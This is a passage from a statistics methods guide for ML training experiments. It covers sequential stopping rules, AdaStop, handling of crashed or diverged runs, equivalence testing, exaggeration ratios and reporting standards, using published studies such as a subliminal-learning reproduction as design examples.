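The developer can split the 24 runs into stages, training a few seeds and checking the scores before deciding whether to continue. This can save compute when the effect is very large or absent. But each check adds another chance of a false positive, so the developer needs to set a stopping rule before the first check.

### Adding seeds until the result is significant

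Suppose the labels have no effect. The developer compares two conditions on four shared seeds and, if the result isn't significant, trains four more and tests all eight. Each test alone has a 5% false positive rate. Because the second test reuses the first four seeds, both tests would give a false positive in about 1.7% of experiments. At least one would give a false positive in 5% + 5% − 1.7%, or about 8.3%.

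| Equally spaced tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

These rates assume a known σ, but t-tests give similar rates. If you keep adding seeds and retesting without a limit, the result will eventually become significant even if the labels have no effect.

The developer can do this without meaning to. Someone who gets p = 0.07 after eight seeds and runs two more, but would have stopped at p = 0.04, is following the same procedure. The false positive rate depends on what the developer would have done with other results, so it is above 5% even if the first test is significant.

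### Planned looks with stricter thresholds

Clinical trials often use group sequential tests, which allow early stopping without raising the overall false positive rate:

1. Before training, fix the number of looks, the number of seeds at each look and the p-value needed to stop.
2. At each look, test all the complete seeds so far. Stop if the p-value is below that look's threshold.
3. If the last look also misses its threshold, report the result as not significant and add no more seeds.

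The simplest method is to divide the 5% equally between the looks, as in a Bonferroni correction. This is slightly too strict because the looks share data. Pocock's rule accounts for the overlap and uses the same threshold at every look, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule is very strict at early looks and keeps the last threshold close to 5%. The table applies these rules to looks after four and eight shared seeds. The last column assumes a true drop of 5 points, a σ of 4 and a ρ of 0.6.

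| Rule | Threshold after 4 seeds | Threshold after 8 seeds | Chance of stopping after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.025 | 0.025 | 30% |
| Pocock | 0.029 | 0.029 | 34% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.005 | 0.048 | 8% |

(The last two rules assume a known σ, so with t-tests on so few seeds the overall rate is only approximately 5%.)

The early look helps the developer very little if the effect is the planned size. With Pocock's rule, comparing two conditions takes about 13 runs on average and 16 at most, with roughly 86% power. A fixed design with seven seeds per condition takes 14 runs and has 87% power. The early look is more useful when the effect might be much larger than planned. If the true drop were 10 points, the developer would stop after four seeds about 86% of the time.

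### Stopping for futility

The developer can also stop early if the experiment is unlikely to succeed. Suppose the developer plans to stop after four seeds if the average drop is below 2 points. The average of four paired differences has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If the labels have no effect, the developer will stop about 87% of the time, which reduces the average number of runs from 16 to about nine. If the true drop is 5 points, the chance of stopping by mistake is just under 5%, and some of those experiments would have failed even with all the seeds.

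Stopping for futility can't raise the false positive rate, because it only removes chances to declare an effect. But an experiment that stops whenever the drop is small will rarely show that expert correction made the assistant worse. Stopping after four seeds also leaves a 95% interval that typically extends 5.7 points either side of the average, so the developer has a reason to use the compute elsewhere but hasn't shown that the labels don't matter.

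### AdaStop

Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, developed a sequential test for comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms. They wanted one that doesn't assume normal scores and can compare more than two algorithms. It works in stages:

1. Choose N, the number of new runs per condition in each stage, and K, the maximum number of stages.
2. Train N runs of each condition. Add up each condition's scores over all the stages so far and take the size of the difference between the two totals.
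3. Shuffle the condition names among the runs within each stage and recalculate the difference, up to 10,000 times. Set the threshold so that about 5%/K of the shuffles exceed it without having exceeded the threshold at an earlier stage.
4. If the real difference is above the threshold, declare the conditions different. Otherwise go on to the next stage, and stop after stage K.

With several conditions, AdaStop first compares the largest difference with the largest difference in each shuffle, then moves on to the next largest. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% across all comparisons and looks.

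Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on scores that Colas and colleagues had published for two algorithms controlling a simulated running robot. Ordinary tests needed 15 runs per algorithm for 80% power.

| Runs per stage | Maximum stages | Maximum runs per algorithm | Average runs used | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 7.6 | 37% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 7.0 | 53% |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 11.0 | 69% |
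| 4 | 5 | 20 | 12.1 | 82% |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 14.5 | 88% |

The fourth row shows an average saving of about three runs per algorithm, but the experimenter must have enough compute for 20. With a hard limit of 15, AdaStop has 69% power, compared with 80% for the ordinary tests. A sequential test therefore suits a team that runs many comparisons from a shared budget better than it suits a team with a fixed budget for a single experiment.

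The savings also depend on the result. Mathieu and colleagues compared four algorithms on five simulated robots and found that five runs each were enough to separate the best algorithm from the others on the running robot. AdaStop used all 30 runs only in comparisons where it found no difference. An optional rule for accepting "no difference" early cut the number of runs from 30 to 10 on one walking robot without changing any conclusion, though its theoretical guarantees are still incomplete.

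The 5% limit on false positives is guaranteed when two conditions have identical score distributions, but it holds only approximately when their averages are equal and their distributions differ. In simulations with five stages of five runs, the false positive rate reached 9.5% when one algorithm's scores had two equal peaks, and 20% when a tenth of its runs did far better than the rest. Mathieu and colleagues advise setting the maximum number of runs per condition to at least 30.

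AdaStop also treats all runs as independent, so it would waste the precision the developer gains from sharing seeds. A paired version could flip the signs of the differences for whole seeds, as the exact test described earlier does, but with eight seeds the smallest p-value that test can produce leaves almost no room to stop early.

### Ordering the runs

Even without planned looks, the budget may shrink partway through. The safest order is to finish every condition on one seed before starting the next seed, as Basavaraj and Kumar did with their three versions of a small language model. If the developer's budget runs out after 12 of the 24 runs, this order leaves four seeds with all three conditions complete. Running one condition at a time would leave eight baseline runs, four expert-corrected runs and none with the re-collected labels.

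Finishing a seed at a time also keeps software changes from falling between conditions. The developer should vary which condition goes first within each seed, so that gradual hardware or software drift doesn't always favour the same condition. If only the comparison between expert-corrected and original labels is essential, the developer could instead complete those two conditions on all eight seeds and run the control last.

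A budget cut that has nothing to do with the scores needs no statistical correction. But if promising scores lead to more funding and disappointing ones end the experiment, that is optional stopping.

### Crashed, diverged and outlying runs

The rule for repeating or excluding runs must be based on the training logs, not the endorsement rate, and ideally someone who hasn't seen the scores should apply it.

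| Problem | Sign in the logs | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Hardware fault, lost connection or time limit | Resume or restart with the same seed |
| Divergence | Infinite loss, or a loss above a limit fixed in advance | Report it as an outcome for its condition |
| Outlier | None, because training finished normally | Keep the run |

The labels can affect how often runs crash. If one set trains the assistant to write longer answers, training with that set may run out of memory more often. The plan should therefore limit restarts to, say, two, and count a run that keeps crashing as diverged.

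A diverged run produces no usable assistant, so it has no meaningful endorsement rate. If the developer would retrain after a divergence, the relevant average covers only the runs that finish, and the developer reports the divergence rate alongside it. To keep the comparison paired, the developer replaces the diverged run's seed in every condition with the next seed from a reserve list. If one condition diverges much more often than the others, that difference may matter more than the endorsement rate.

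Excluding even one seed can change the result noticeably. The eight paired differences in the earlier example averaged −5 points. Without the seed that had the largest drop, the average is −4.3, and without the one that had the smallest, it is −5.6. If the developer excludes a seed that has a score, they should report the results both with and without it.

### When the result isn't significant

A p-value above 5% can mean that the effect is small or that the experiment had too little power to detect it. The confidence interval and the minimum detectable effect help distinguish these cases.

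*A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (Franklin, 2026) compares ways of fine-tuning a model on data that stays on many separate devices. One method stops sending part of the adapter after a fixed number of rounds, and another uses the training loss to decide when to stop. With a 1.1B model, their final losses differed by 0.0043. With a 3B model and three seeds per method, their average losses differed by only 0.0000125, and a paired t-test gave p = 0.997.

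Despite that p-value, the methods could still differ. The 95% interval runs from −0.0114 to 0.0114, so the true difference could be more than twice the one in the smaller model, and Franklin therefore declines to call the methods equivalent. The interval implies that the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 0.0046. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 0.0043 with 80% power would take about 11 seeds.

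A statistically insignificant result can still rule out some effect sizes. Basavaraj and Kumar's planned primary comparison was between the unmodified model and a control with an arbitrary component removed. The control's loss was 0.0011 nats higher (p = 0.197), and a t-interval calculated from their figures runs from −0.0007 to 0.0028. Removing an arbitrary component could therefore be neutral or slightly harmful, but it is unlikely to have reduced the loss by anything close to the 0.0029 nats achieved by removing the component they were studying. A direct comparison of the two modified versions confirmed the difference (p = 0.0018).

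### Testing for equivalence

To show that an effect is too small to matter, the developer can run an equivalence test. It takes the claim that the effect is at least 5 points in either direction as its starting assumption and looks for evidence against it. The usual method consists of two one-sided t-tests:

1. Test whether the true difference is above −5 points.
2. Test whether it is below +5 points.
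3. Declare equivalence only if both tests are significant at 5%.

Suppose the endorsement rate averages 1 point lower with the re-collected labels than with the original labels over eight shared seeds, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The standard error is 3.6/√8, or about 1.27. The first test gives t = (−1 + 5)/1.27, or about 3.2, and p = 0.008. The second gives t = (−1 − 5)/1.27, or about −4.7, and p = 0.001. Both are significant, so the developer can conclude that re-collecting the labels changed the rate by less than 5 points.

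Equivalently, the developer can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests is run at the 5% significance level. The table shows how to read different averages from the same design.

| Average difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | −12.0 to −6.0 | −11.4 to −6.6 | The drop is larger than 5 points |
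| −5 | −8.0 to −2.0 | −7.4 to −2.6 | There is a drop, but it may be too small to matter |
| −2.8 | −5.8 to 0.2 | −5.2 to −0.4 | Unresolved |
| −1 | −4.0 to 2.0 | −3.4 to 1.4 | Any effect is smaller than 5 points |

If the true difference is zero, eight seeds have about a 94% chance of showing equivalence. If the true drop is 2 points, the chance falls to about 69%. With three seeds and the same standard deviation, the 90% interval extends 6 points either side of the average, so even an observed difference of zero wouldn't establish equivalence.

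The margin has to be set in the plan, because a developer who chooses it after seeing the interval can make almost any result count as equivalent.

### Refusing to interpret small differences

Sometimes the budget can't cover enough seeds for every condition. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) trained an 8B model on physics problems by reinforcement learning and tried five ways of supplying knowledge the model seemed to lack. The baseline had two seeds and each of the other conditions had one. Intervals calculated by resampling the 87 test problems left out the variation between runs, so Yang estimated that variation from the two baseline seeds and added it. This gave a minimum detectable effect of about 0.03 on a score from 0 to 1, and the paper bases no claim on a smaller difference.

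Putting hints in the training prompts raised the score by 0.009 over one baseline seed and 0.019 over the other, but Yang doesn't count this as a gain because of the limit. Training on a teacher's worked solutions lowered the score by 0.052 and 0.041, which is beyond the limit.

This is more careful than ignoring seeds, but two runs give a very poor estimate of σ. For normal scores, the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. The real limit could easily be several times 0.03, so confirming even the apparent harm from the worked solutions would take more seeds. Yang's results are better for screening out small gains than for confirming the larger differences.

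### Why significant results from weak designs are too large

An underpowered experiment reaches significance only when the observed effect is large compared with its estimated error, so its significant results are a biased selection. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend calculating the size of this bias both before and after collecting data. They use "Type M error", or "exaggeration ratio", for the factor by which an estimate might overstate the effect, and "Type S error" for an estimate in the wrong direction.

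The calculation requires a plausible true effect from outside the experiment, because the observed one may already be inflated. The developer can use the 5-point effect from the plan. With three independent seeds per condition, the difference between averages has a standard error of 4 × √(2/3), or 3.3 points. The table shows the average size of the estimates that would be significant in a t-test.

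| Design | True drop | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 independent seeds | 5 points | 22% | 8.3 points | 1.7 | 0.2% |
| 3 independent seeds | 2 points | 8% | 6.7 points | 3.4 | 9% |
| 3 shared seeds | 5 points | 29% | 6.2 points | 1.2 | Under 0.1% |
| 8 shared seeds | 5 points | 92% | 5.1 points | 1.03 | Almost never |

With three independent seeds, a developer who got a significant result would typically report a drop of about 8 points when the true drop was 5. If the true drop were 2 points, the reported drop would typically be more than three times too large. The exaggeration is smaller with three shared seeds, partly because significance then depends heavily on whether the three differences happen to be close together. When they are close by chance, the confidence interval is also too narrow.

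Stopping early also inflates the estimated drop. Under Pocock's rule, if the true drop is 5 points, the average drop measured in the experiments that stop after four seeds would be 6.1 points.

Statisticians disagree about whether these measures are worth using. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, recommends them to other researchers but typically would not use them directly, because he prefers not to summarise data by statistical significance. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they don't help researchers design or interpret a study, and argues for testing against a minimum effect instead. In the earlier example, where the average drop was 5 points with a standard error of 1.22, the developer could use such a test to show that the drop is larger than 1 point (one-sided p = 0.007), but not that it is larger than 5.

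A developer can answer the practical question more directly by testing against a minimum effect. The exaggeration ratio is still useful for reading other people's experiments, especially when a large effect comes from three seeds, and similar experiments may have failed and gone unpublished.

### Breadth instead of more seeds

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* relies on testing many conditions, with only five seeds for each. A teacher model is told to love pandas, for example, and then writes sequences of numbers or chess moves. A student model trains on them, and the experimenters check whether it now names pandas as its favourite animal more often. The study did this for animals, actors and politicians with three models. It completed about 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed in 518 GPU-hours, an average of less than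 half an hour each.

The study does not correct for testing many traits, on the grounds that each trait is one replication of the general claim that preferences can pass through unrelated data. It warns against reading a narrow interval for one trait as an independently significant result.

For the average effect across traits, this argument is sound. Let τ² be the variance of the true effect between traits and σ² the variance between seeds. With m traits and k seeds for each, and independent errors, the average has variance

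(τ² + σ²/k) / m

Adding seeds per trait shrinks only the second term, while adding traits shrinks both. If τ and σ are equal, 50 runs split into ten traits with five seeds each give a variance of 0.12σ², and 50 traits with one seed each give 0.04σ². Using more traits also captures variation between datasets, which adding seeds doesn't. In this study, the seed controls the adapter's initial weights and the order of the data, but all five students for a trait train on the same teacher-written dataset.

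The argument is weaker for claims about particular traits or models. One model became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the corresponding data, but five seeds sharing one dataset can't show whether that would recur with new data. The study had only three models, and one showed almost no effect, so it is weak evidence about how common the effect is among models. Traits within a category also share control models, so their errors aren't fully independent.

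The developer can't get the same benefit by dividing the endorsement rate into tax, medicine and history, because all the topics come from the same 24 runs. Breadth would require new training runs, for example on several starting models or with labels from several panels of experts. Those runs would test a more general claim but leave fewer seeds for the 8B assistant.

### What to report

A reader can check most of the problems described so far if the developer publishes the following:

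- The score of every run, labelled with its seed and condition. An average and a standard deviation don't allow a paired analysis. Published scores can also be useful later, as when Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on runs from an earlier study.
- What the seed changed and what stayed fixed, including the data, reward model, starting checkpoint, hardware and software version. Franklin discloses that the three seeds of the adaptive method at 3B also used different revisions of the code, so differences between those runs may not all come from the seed.
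- The primary outcome, the smallest effect that matters, the planned number of seeds, the family of comparisons and any planned looks, with the date on which the developer fixed them. Later changes need a reason.
- Every run that crashed, diverged or stopped early, and the rule that decided what happened to it. Yang's list of conditions includes two that stopped after 4 and 11 training updates and another that paused after 11.
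- The estimated effect with its interval, whether or not it is significant, and the minimum detectable effect calculated from the observed spread.
- The compute for the whole project, including pilots, tuning and abandoned conditions. Basavaraj and Kumar list their eight seeds and report 17 GPU-hours of training, and they kept an earlier pilot, which used an eighth as much text per run, out of the main analysis.
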